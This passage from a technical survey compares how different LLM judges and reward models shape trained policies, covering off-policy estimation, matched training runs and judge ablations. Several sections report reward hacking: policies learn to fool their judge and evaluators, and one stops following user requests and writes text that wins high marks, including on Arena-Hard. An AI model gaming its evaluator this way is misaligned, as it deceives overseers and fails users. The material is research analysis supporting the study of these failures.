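An answer that the new policy π is three times as likely to write as π₀ counts three times. The method needs overlap, meaning that π₀ must have some chance of writing every answer that π might write. Long answers make this difficult in practice because the weight multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). If π gives each token in a 100-token answer a probability 5% higher than π₀ does, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and a few answers like this can dominate the estimate.

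Landesberg and Narayan measure overlap with a statistic they call target-typicality coverage. They find the region containing the 90% of the new policy's answers with the highest average probability per token, then calculate what share of the logged answers falls in that region. They advise against relying on reweighted logs if the share is below 70%. The effective sample size in the table measures how evenly the weights are spread. At 1%, 5,000 logged answers carry about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones.

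| Policy | Coverage by the logs | Effective sample size | Residual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 80% | 26% | pass |
| Different system prompt | 49% | 0.6% | pass |
| Larger model | 19% | 0.7% | pass |
| Deliberately poor | 26% | 0.4% | fail |

Only the clone reached the threshold, and an evaluator has little reason to estimate a clone's value. Ordinary reweighting put 38% of policy pairs in the right order, worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80% for every policy, but it could not add answers missing from the logs, and accuracy rose only to 47%.

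The clone was the same model as the base policy, so its effective sample size should have been close to 100%. The low value suggests that the hosting service's probability figures were unreliable, but Landesberg and Narayan say they can't separate this cause from the missing answers. The 70% threshold is specific to their set-up: they chose it so that about 5,000 answers could reveal a difference of about 0.02 between policies.

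### Logs, a simulator and a small experiment

When users can choose which model they use, their tastes can affect both that choice and their ratings in the product's logs. Suppose half of all users like terse summaries and rate them 0.9, while the other half rate them 0.5. The true average across all users is 0.7. If those who like terse summaries provide 80% of the terse model's logged ratings because they choose it more often, its logged average is 0.82. Collecting more logs of the same kind would reduce random error but leave this bias in place.

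Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, deal with this by separating the generation of answers from their scoring. A simulator reruns each model on stored prompts to produce its answers. A small experiment assigns models to users at random and records the outcomes, such as ratings. From the experiment, an analyst estimates r(x, m), the average rating for answer m to prompt x. The value of model a on prompt x is then

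q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)]

where M is an answer that the simulator generates with model a for prompt x. Averaging q over prompts gives the model's overall value. Because assignment is random, r reflects everyone who might send that prompt and not just a model's fans.

This formula does not use the logs. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the simulator and the experiment are enough to determine the value of each model in the experiment. Logs can only make the estimate of r more precise, for instance by providing a first estimate that the randomised ratings then correct. For each model in the experiment, a plain average of its randomised ratings would also be unbiased, but the simulator lets an analyst learn r from all the models' ratings together and apply it to each model's answers.

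The researchers tested several ways of using logs to choose a model for each of 48 news articles. Each article had summaries from 20 models, scored by a language-model judge, and the researchers created artificial logs and experiments by sampling from these summaries. They measured each method's regret, the average quality lost by using the models it chose instead of the best model for each article (lower is better).

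| Log entries | Randomised ratings | Regret with the experiment only | Regret with the best method using logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

Adding the logs helped with 20 randomised ratings and made almost no difference with 200. Chance may account for much of the benefit with 20, because the experiment-only method's regret differed by 0.003 between the two log sizes even though that method ignores the logs. The benchmark is also a mild test of confounding, since a method that used only the uncorrected logs did about as well as the best one. When Jin and Syrgkanis scored the same summaries with a stricter formula, average regret was 0.038 for the experiment-only method, 0.042 for the method that had done best overall, and 0.048 for the logs alone.

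A second benchmark, on software bug fixes, showed that the value of logs depends on what the reward measures. Features learned from the logs, such as a patch's size, helped when the reward mostly reflected those features. Once the reward's weight on fixing the bug passed about 0.25, methods that used logged outcomes directly did better.

The identification result depends on several assumptions that ordinary product data can't fully test:

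- The simulator must receive everything that affects the deployed model's answers, including retrieved documents and stored memories.
- Users may influence an answer only through the recorded prompt. Jin and Syrgkanis note that this fails in conversations with several turns, where each message depends on how the user reacted to the last answer.
- A model may affect ratings only through the answer itself. If users can see the model's name or notice its speed, they may rate identical answers differently.
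- People with the same tastes must rate the same answer to the same prompt alike in the experiment and after deployment. For the overall values, the experiment's prompts must also represent the population of interest.

### A policy's value and a judge's effect

*Causal Judge Evaluation* and *The Partial Testimony of Logs* both estimate how good given policies are. This is a causal question, because it concerns what would happen if users received one policy's answers instead of another's. It is a different question from whether training with a judge made a policy better. In the earlier mathematics example, a perfect estimator would measure the gain after training with judge j, but it would not show that the worked solutions produced that gain. To find that out, the team would also need to train policies with shuffled scores and evaluate them.

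Records of past training runs can't easily supply the missing evidence. An analyst could compare policies that started equally strong but trained with different judges, but the records in the earlier example contain no such pairs because only the strong policies trained with judge j. This is the same overlap problem, with judges instead of answers. A larger collection of runs might contain suitable pairs, but adjustment accounts only for recorded confounders. For example, skilled teams may choose better judges and also prepare better training data, and an analyst can't tell from the records alone whether this happened.

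If matched policies do exist, calibrated scores can make them cheaper to evaluate. The residual test then has to cover every policy in the comparison. Writing π_j and π_k for the policies trained with judges j and k,

V(π_j) − V(π_k) = (E_j[f] − E_k[f]) + (E_j[Y − f] − E_k[Y − f])

where V is a policy's true value and E_j and E_k are averages over the two policies' answers. The second bracket is the difference between their mean residuals. If the evaluator uses judge j to score both policies, the calibrated scores are more likely to overrate π_j, which has trained to please that judge. Overrating π_j by 0.05 and π_k by nothing would turn a true tie into an apparent win for j. Scoring both policies with a judge that played no part in training either one removes the most obvious source of this error, but trusted labels for both are still necessary to check for others.

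## What do otherwise identical training runs with different judges show?

Records of past training rarely include identical policies that were then trained with different judges, but researchers can create them. In a set of matched runs, they copy one starting policy, train each copy with a different judge and keep the rest of the procedure the same. The difference between a copy trained with judge j and one trained with judge k estimates Y(j) − Y(k).

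### What stays fixed

Matched runs share the starting weights, prompts, training algorithm, settings, number of updates and final test. How closely they match in other respects depends on how developers use the judge. In best-of-n selection, every judge can choose from the same stored answers, so training noise doesn't affect the comparison. In DPO, the starting policy writes all its answers before training begins, and the runs differ only in the pairs each judge picks.

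In PPO and GRPO, the runs' answers diverge after the first update because each policy has been updated with a different judge's rewards. This divergence is part of the judge's effect, and researchers shouldn't try to remove it. A judge may score the starting policy's answers accurately and then misjudge the answers that its rewards have encouraged.

The final test should be independent of the judges, and human voters shouldn't know which judge trained the policy they are rating.

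### Nine judges, one policy and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, as the starting policy. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena users and the rest from two benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics. Nine reward models scored the policy's 128,000 answers, and each judge's scores produced a set of DPO pairs by the recipe described earlier. For each prompt, they drew the rejected answer's rank at random and used the same rank for all nine judges, so the random part of the recipe was matched too.

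The nine trained policies and three unaltered Llama models were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Their Arena scores come from 12,190 blind votes, about 2,030 per model. The last column of the table shows how often each judge preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one from the same model, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Judge used in training | Judge's size (billion parameters) | Policy's Arena score | 95% interval | Judge's accuracy (%) |
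|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70 | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 69 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8 | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 62 |
| InternLM2-7B | 7 | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 60 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 8 | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 64 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 8 | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 61 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 8 | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 61 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 27 | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56 |
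| InternLM2-20B | 20 | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 63 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 340 | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 61 |

On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their battles. The best policy led the untrained one by 38 points, so it should win about 55% of the time. This margin is modest, but it left the policy only 12 points behind Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size.

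The choice of judge mattered. Four judges produced policies whose intervals lie entirely above that of the untrained policy, while four others produced policies that scored 2 to 6 points below it, well within the margin of error. Appearance explains only a little of the difference. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for answer length and formatting, the best policy's lead over the untrained one fell from 38 points to 32, and the order of the top five stayed the same.

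These results answer the comparison question for one policy and one algorithm. They don't settle the information question, because the untrained policy went through no DPO. Four judges brought no gain, so DPO alone probably doesn't raise the score much, although a judge with misleading scores could have cancelled out such a gain. The intervals are also too narrow for a comparison of judges. Each judge trained only one policy, so the intervals reflect the limited number of votes but not the variation between seeds.

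### Good at selecting, poor at training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used matched comparisons to check a new benchmark for reward models. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the judge has to find the one good answer among four.

For best-of-16 selection, they had 113 reward models choose from the same stored answers to problems in mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other areas. A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the average score of the answers it chose. A high correlation is unsurprising, since both tests require a judge to pick good answers from a fixed set. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers had also tried stronger models, but too many of their answers were correct, which left the judges little to choose between.

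They then used PPO to train copies of the same Tulu model with 17 judges they had built. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The selection and PPO scores below come from different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| How the team built the judges | Number | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu models, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
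| From Tulu models, with Skywork preference data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From Tulu models, with preference labels flipped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Among the nine judges in the first row, accuracy varied by 19 points but PPO results varied by only 1.2. Even that small spread may be noise, because two of the nine had the same starting model, preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and their policies still scored 59.5 and 60.3. Once a judge of this type was reasonably accurate, further accuracy made no detectable difference to PPO results.

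The judges built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best at selecting answers, yet two of their three policies finished less than two points above the starting policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the judges' lineage. Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but different developers then trained them differently. In the closest comparison, three judges had the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. The policy trained with the judge built from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 60.4, while those trained with the two judges built from Llama Instruct scored 54.5 and 55.8. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They recommend building a judge from the policy's own lineage instead of downloading the one with the highest benchmark score.

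However, every policy in the experiment was a Tulu model, so the results would look the same if Llama-based judges were poor at training policies of any lineage. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of judge would distinguish the two explanations. If lineage matters, the Llama-based judges should do better with that policy.

A lineage effect might arise because judges favour answers from their own base model's family. In a separate test, reward models ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts, and each kind of judge placed its own family's answers somewhat higher than the other judges did. A Llama-based judge might therefore train a Tulu policy towards a style that doesn't suit it, but nobody has tested that link in these runs.

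### One recipe for every judge, or the best recipe for each?

Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint they found for each judge across several training settings. This makes the comparison fairer, since settings that suit one judge may not suit another. But it also inflates the scores, because random error affects which checkpoint scores highest. If the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score among ten equally good checkpoints would be about 0.8 points too high on average. That is most of the 1.2-point spread among the nine Tulu-based judges, and the inflation would be larger for a judge with more checkpoints to choose from.

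Reporting the best checkpoint can also hide reward hacking. If a policy improves and then gets worse as it learns to exploit its judge, the reported score comes from before the decline. A developer who can't measure the outcome during training would not know when to stop.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead built every judge with the same recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a paper on training Nvidia's reasoning models. The judges were reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all from the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. They used each judge to train a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, then tested the resulting policies on the chat benchmark ArenaHard and several tests of mathematics and programming.

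The policy trained with the largest judge had the best ArenaHard score after adjustment for style. The smallest judge's policy scored much higher without that adjustment than with it, and its answers grew longer during training. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reward hacking. The largest judge's policy also scored about 3 percentage points higher than the smallest judge's on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, a difference of about one of its 30 problems. The choice of judge changed scores on programming tests by less than 1 point.

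Using the same recipe for every judge can favour some of them, though. In an earlier experiment, training with the 7-billion-parameter judge became unstable after about 350 steps. Wang and colleagues then changed how they averaged the loss and limited extreme rewards. Training stayed stable for 950 steps, and the ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. The 72-billion-parameter judge, tested on a stronger policy, did just as well without these measures. The comparison of judge sizes left them out, so some of the largest judge's advantage may arise because the smallest judge needed them and the largest didn't.

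Both approaches are valid. Using a fixed recipe estimates what will happen if a developer puts a new judge into an existing training process, while tuning the recipe for each judge estimates what the judge can achieve when the developer has the time and outcome data to adapt the process to it.

### Swapping a judge and observing its accuracy

To learn which judges make good training signals, researchers often measure some property of each judge, usually its accuracy on a benchmark, and correlate it with the results of the matched runs. Swapping judges is an intervention, but this correlation is observational, because the researchers did not assign each judge's accuracy, and the judges also differ in size, training data and lineage.

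A simple model makes the problem explicit. Let A_j be the accuracy of judge j, Z_j another property of the same judge, and suppose that

Y(j) = a + b·A_j + c·Z_j + noise

Here b is the effect of raising a judge's accuracy while leaving Z alone. If the noise is unrelated to accuracy, a line fitted to outcomes and accuracy alone will, on average, have the slope

b + c · cov(A, Z) / var(A)

The second term is the bias from Z. It disappears only if Z has no effect on the policy or is uncorrelated with accuracy among the judges in the study. More runs per judge would reduce the noise but leave this term unchanged.

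In the PPO results of Malik and colleagues, the correlation between a judge's benchmark accuracy and the result of training depends heavily on which judges are included. Calculated from their published scores, it is 0.72 over all 17 judges but −0.72 without the three trained on flipped labels. The sign changes because the most accurate of the remaining 14 judges are the ones built from Llama Instruct, so accuracy is a proxy for mismatched lineage.

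Flipping the labels was an intervention on accuracy, and it made training worse, so accuracy matters when it is very low. But the correlation doesn't establish that a developer with a decent judge would get a better policy by raising the judge's benchmark score.

The same distinction applies to the lineage and size results. Malik and colleagues chose each judge's starting model and kept the preference data the same, so they assigned lineage, at least in their closest comparison. Wang and colleagues assigned size within one model family. Both results are interventional evidence about a property of the judge, although changing the starting model or its size also changes many other things, including accuracy.

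### How many judges does a correlation rest on?

Frick and colleagues correlated the Arena scores of their nine trained policies with various measures of the nine judges. The best predictor was accuracy on human preferences, meaning how often a judge agrees with an Arena user about which of two answers is better. They report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations. How well a judge ranked whole models was almost uncorrelated with the policies' Arena scores, and the judge's score on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, was negatively correlated with them.

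A correlation of 0.77 across nine judges has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. Even this interval is too optimistic, because Frick and colleagues examined more than 70 combinations of measure and prompt type, and the highest of many noisy correlations is usually too high. A single judge can also change the result substantially. In the table of Arena scores above, the correlation between accuracy in picking correct answers and the Arena score falls from 0.60 to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. The nine judges are also not fully independent, since six of them form three pairs, each from a single developer.

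*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which of two generally good answers suits a particular user. To check whether the benchmark predicts downstream results, Ma, Gao and colleagues used even fewer judges, six reward models from the Skywork and InternLM2 families, for best-of-16 selection and for PPO. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger language model rated its answers against each user's stated needs.

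The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the outcome was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor because two older personalised benchmarks had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14. But six judges are too few to support this claim, since a random ranking of them would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

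InternLM2-1.8B accounts for most of the disagreement. It was the least accurate of the six judges, yet it produced the second-best policy. Without it, the PPO correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Neither figure is a good estimate of how the benchmark would perform on a new set of judges.

Ma and colleagues defend their rankings with narrow confidence intervals, about 3 percentage points either side of each judge's accuracy. These intervals show that roughly 1,000 test examples per domain are enough to measure one judge's accuracy. They don't measure how much the correlation, which is based on six judges, would change with different judges. They also don't cover training noise, which may be large here. After training with the biggest Skywork judge, the policy's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society and culture.

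### What else differed between the judges

Judge size is an obvious possible confounder, and its effect is clearer when researchers vary it while holding other properties fixed. Wang and colleagues found that larger judges trained better policies when model family and preference data were the same. Size was a poor guide among judges that developers had released separately. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the 340-billion-parameter judge came last, and InternLM2-7B beat InternLM2-20B by 31 Arena points. In Ma and colleagues' tests of six judges, InternLM2-7B came first and InternLM2-20B came last. The two InternLM2 judges probably differ in some way besides size that affects training.

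A judge's preference data can also matter. In the PPO experiment, the two judges trained only on Skywork data produced worse policies than judges trained from the same starting model with Tulu data. Malik and colleagues suggest this happened because PPO used prompts from the Tulu data, which the Skywork-only judges were not trained on. A judge's accuracy on a general benchmark doesn't show how closely its training prompts match those a developer will use.

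Another possible confounder is a judge's closeness to the platform that measures the outcome. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, Chatbot Arena supplied most of the training prompts, the human-preference test and the final votes. A judge that has learned Arena users' tastes should agree with them more often in the test and produce a policy they like, even if other users would not. Consistent with this explanation, adjusting the Arena scores for style slightly weakened their correlation with the human-preference measures but left their correlation with the correctness measures unchanged.

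The two best judges in that experiment, the Athene models, come from the company Nexusflow. Its *Athene-Llama3-70B* page lists seven developers of a related chat model, four of whom also co-authored the matched-run experiment. The page advertises the chat model's score on a benchmark described as a proxy for Chatbot Arena. Blind voting prevents users from favouring a judge's makers, so the overlap doesn't undermine the finding that the Athene judges produced the best policies for Arena users. But if the Athene judges also learned from Arena votes, their high accuracy on the human-preference test and their policies' high Arena scores would share a cause. The correlation between accuracy and Arena scores would then be a poor guide for a developer whose users want something different from Arena users.

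## Which property of the judge made the difference?

Reward models from different developers differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which difference mattered. In an ablation, which is more controlled, researchers build two versions of a judge that differ in one feature, use each to train a copy of the same policy, and compare the resulting policies.

An ablation measures the total effect of a feature of the judge, including the effects of everything else that changes with it. Suppose a team gives a judge a written rubric and the trained policies improve. The rubric may have made the judge more accurate, but it may also have made tied scores rarer or the judge harder to fool, so the experiment shows that the rubric helped but not why. To attribute the improvement to one of these properties, the team would have to show that the others stayed the same, or change them separately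 in further ablations.

### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning trains better policies than one that gives only a score. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples.

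The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score alone. The reasoning judges first learned, through distillation, to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. GRPO then rewarded them for giving scores close to gpt-oss-120b's. Liu and colleagues used the judges to train three policies from the Llama and Qwen families for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

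The table shows the main ablations. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and gpt-oss-120b, multiplied by 100, so 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.82 | Rise, then collapse |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rise, then collapse |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.94 | Keep rising to a high level |
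| Reasoning, 8B | 89.34 | Keep rising to a high level |
| Reasoning, 4B, no distillation | 85.10 | Never reach a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, no distillation | 85.99 | Never reach a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 85.99 | In between |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.88 | Worse than with medium effort |

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up with almost perfect scores from their own judge while their gold scores fell, which is reward hacking. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the 14B judge, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

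A judge's agreement with the gold evaluator predicted these results poorly. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement, 89.72, led to reward hacking, while training with a judge at 85.94 produced policies that the gold evaluator scored highly. Three reasoning judges whose agreement was almost exactly 86 produced three different outcomes.

The judges that produced high gold scores had all learned from gpt-oss-120b's long reasoning. In an ablation, removing distillation from the 4B judge lowered its agreement by less than a point but brought the reward hacking back, so reasoning was not enough by itself. A non-reasoning judge still led to reward hacking when it used rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt. Shorter reasoning gave worse results, but the low-effort judge also had fewer training examples (125,000), so length may not explain all of its deficit.

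However, the high gold scores did not reflect good answers. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it consistently wrote text that led gpt-oss-120b to give it high marks. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this didn't help.

The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, which uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs. With only 8 billion parameters, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge that compares two answers at a time scored even higher, again by fooling the evaluator.

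The ablation shows that distilling the reasoning of the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, into a judge raised the scores that the gold evaluator gave to policies trained with that judge. But those scores had stopped measuring quality, so the ablation doesn't show that distilled judges train better policies. Every policy may have learned to exploit its own judge. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably shares its weaknesses, so tricks that work on the judge also work on the gold evaluator. Tricks that work on the other judges may not work on gpt-oss-120b, which then gives those policies lower scores. If so, the experiment measured how closely each judge's weaknesses matched the gold evaluator's. Distilling the reasoning of a different strong model, while keeping gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator, would test this explanation.

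Reasoning doesn't reliably help in other settings. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), adding reasoning improved one judge but made another worse, and judges with similar accuracy before training performed differently once training began.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) first observed an association and then tested it by intervention. They studied judges that write a rationale before choosing the better of two answers. Two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. Rewards rose in both runs, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on tests of reasoning, programming and conversation, while the copy trained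 with RRM-32B collapsed.

They suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, it might prefer the more sympathetic reply to an upset user only because that reply had bullet points. To measure this, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for each pair of answers, then check whether the judge's rationale identified the same decisive difference. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had rationales that failed the check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. But the two judges also differ in size and training, so this comparison alone can't show that unsound rationales caused the collapse.

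Lai and colleagues therefore retrained two judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two ways with the same settings. One version of each judge earned a reward for every correct verdict, and the other only if its rationale also matched the reference. The last column gives the average score, across eight tests, of a policy trained with each judge. The policy averaged 53.9 before training.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 (%) | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 (%) | Unsound rationales, HelpSteer3 (%) | Policy's average score |
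|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, not retrained | 72.9 | 82.7 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 89.2 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and rationales | 73.1 | 89.8 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B, not retrained | 74.1 | 87.9 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 88.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and rationales | 76.3 | 92.0 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

Rewarding sound rationales raised the policy's average by 2.1 points with the 8B judge and 2.3 with the 14B judge, compared with rewarding verdicts alone. This is much better evidence than the comparison between the original two judges, but the retraining changed more than the rationales.

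The 14B judge also became more accurate, by 3.9 points on RewardBench 2, so its result could be due to sounder rationales, higher accuracy, or both. The 8B comparison better isolates the effect of sound rationales, because accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on any of the three benchmarks while the share of unsound rationales fell by 10 points.

Even in the 8B comparison, the judges rewarded for rationales had help in training from two stronger models that the others didn't. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, and gpt-oss-120b decided whether each judge's rationale matched. The judges may have learned other things from these models that made their rewards more useful. Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the references for measuring unsound rationales, so part of the measured improvement may come from judges learning to write what Gemini would write.

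One comparison in the table fits the explanation poorly. Rewarding the 14B judge for verdicts alone raised its share of unsound rationales from 40.0% to 46.9%, but the policy trained with it did not get worse. A small rise in the judge's accuracy may have offset the increase in unsound rationales.

The policy gains are uncertain because Lai and colleagues report only one score per judge, without the variation between seeds. Much of the improvement also comes from WildBench and Arena-Hard, the two tests scored by a judge. Without them, the average gain from rewarding rationales falls to 0.9 points with the 8B judge and 1.7 with the 14B judge.

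Lai and colleagues also report that accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only 0.37 with policy results, compared with 0.95 for a score that counts a verdict only if its rationale is sound. Most of this difference comes from RRM-32B. Across the six judges in the table, the correlations are 0.81 and 0.90, which are too close to distinguish with so few judges.

A second team reached the same diagnosis in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). The team added a reward for rationales that agree with human ones, which raised its measure of agreement from 25% to 37%.

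### Changing only the format of the verdict

A judge's scoring format is easier to change in isolation, because the underlying model can stay the same. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The judge marked each rubric criterion true or false in one set of runs and rated it from 0 to 10 in the other. They tested every trained policy on two benchmarks in its field, which gives 16 comparisons between the formats.

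Ratings won 10 of the 16 comparisons. If the formats were equally good, a split of 10 to 6 or wider, in either direction, would occur by chance about 45% of the time (sign test), so the result is no evidence that ratings are better.

Even this statistical test treats the comparisons as more independent than they are, because each training condition supplies two of the 16, one for each test. Averaging each condition's results across the two tests leaves eight comparisons, and ratings did better in five of them.

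The results look better for ratings when gpt-oss-20b is the judge. Ratings then did better in seven of eight comparisons (p = 0.07), with an average gain of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the two tests are averaged, ratings did better in all four comparisons (p = 0.125). But this subgroup stands out only because of its results, so the p-values overstate the evidence. A new experiment with gpt-oss-20b could settle whether ratings are better with this judge.

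Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help because they produce fewer ties between answers, which leaves GRPO more to learn from. Ratings did reduce ties in all eight training settings. But in the four settings that used the Qwen judge, ratings won only three of eight comparisons, so fewer ties were evidently not enough to improve the policy.

Another ablation had a much larger effect on ties. When the Qwen judge assessed all the criteria for a science answer in a single call instead of one at a time, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. Test scores fell in three of the four comparisons, by 0.011 to 0.039, and rose by 0.004 in the fourth. Assessing all the criteria together also made this judge more lenient, so ties may not have caused the whole loss.

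The third ablation varied whether and when the judge wrote a critique. Judges that gave a verdict and then a critique produced the best policy, or tied for the best, in 12 of 16 cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken critique can mislead a weak judge if it comes before the verdict. That could explain why verdict-first judges did better than critique-first judges, but not why they also beat judges that wrote no critique in 12 of 16 comparisons. A critique can't influence a verdict the judge has already written, so that advantage must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Some of these differences were almost 0.02, larger than the average gain from ratings.

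All three ablations also share the same baseline, a judge that writes a critique and then marks one criterion true or false. If the baseline's runs turned out badly by chance, every alternative would look better than it is, and a team could mistake one piece of bad luck for several separate improvements.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy does matter when judges differ greatly in it, since flipped-label judges produced poor policies. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics in 12 combinations of policy and judge, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges that were better at separating correct from incorrect solutions before training tended to be fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). But the study did not manipulate this ability, and 12 combinations were too few to separate its effect from that of the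 gap in ability between judge and policy. Being harder to fool also didn't make a judge useful. No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 0.04 at any checkpoint, while rewarding the larger policy for correct answers raised its accuracy by 0.054.

Theoretical work explains why two equally accurate judges can train a policy differently. In Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the judge puts in the right order. It ignores how far apart the scores are, which the reward variance captures. For a policy π, a prompt x and a judge's reward r, the reward variance is

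Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are two independent answers from π. A judge that scores four answers 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 may have them in perfect order, but its reward variance is tiny.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time training needs to raise a policy's average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the starting reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, so dividing that variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. This holds for the true reward as well as the judge's. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

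Reward variance depends on the policy. A judge may separate one policy's answers clearly and give nearly identical scores to another's, so the best judge for one policy may not be the best for the other. Benchmarks that test judges on a fixed set of answers can't detect this. The policy's effect on reward variance may be another reason why judges built from Llama Instruct did poorly at training Tulu policies, though nobody has measured the judges' reward variance in those runs.

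High variance alone does not make a judge useful, since random scores can also vary widely. The theorems also concern basic policy-gradient training, where wider gaps between scores produce larger updates, whereas GRPO ignores the overall scale of the scores. Razin and colleagues report that the theory's implications also hold in experiments with GRPO, but they first normalise the judges' scores so that variance reflects how well a judge separates answers and not just the scale it uses.

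### Errors that help

Some of a judge's mistakes can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show this in a simplified model with one prompt, in which learning about one answer gives the policy no information about the others. Training changes an answer's logit, the raw score from which the policy calculates its probability, at the rate

p(y) × (r(y) − V)

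where p(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than a rare answer that is much better.

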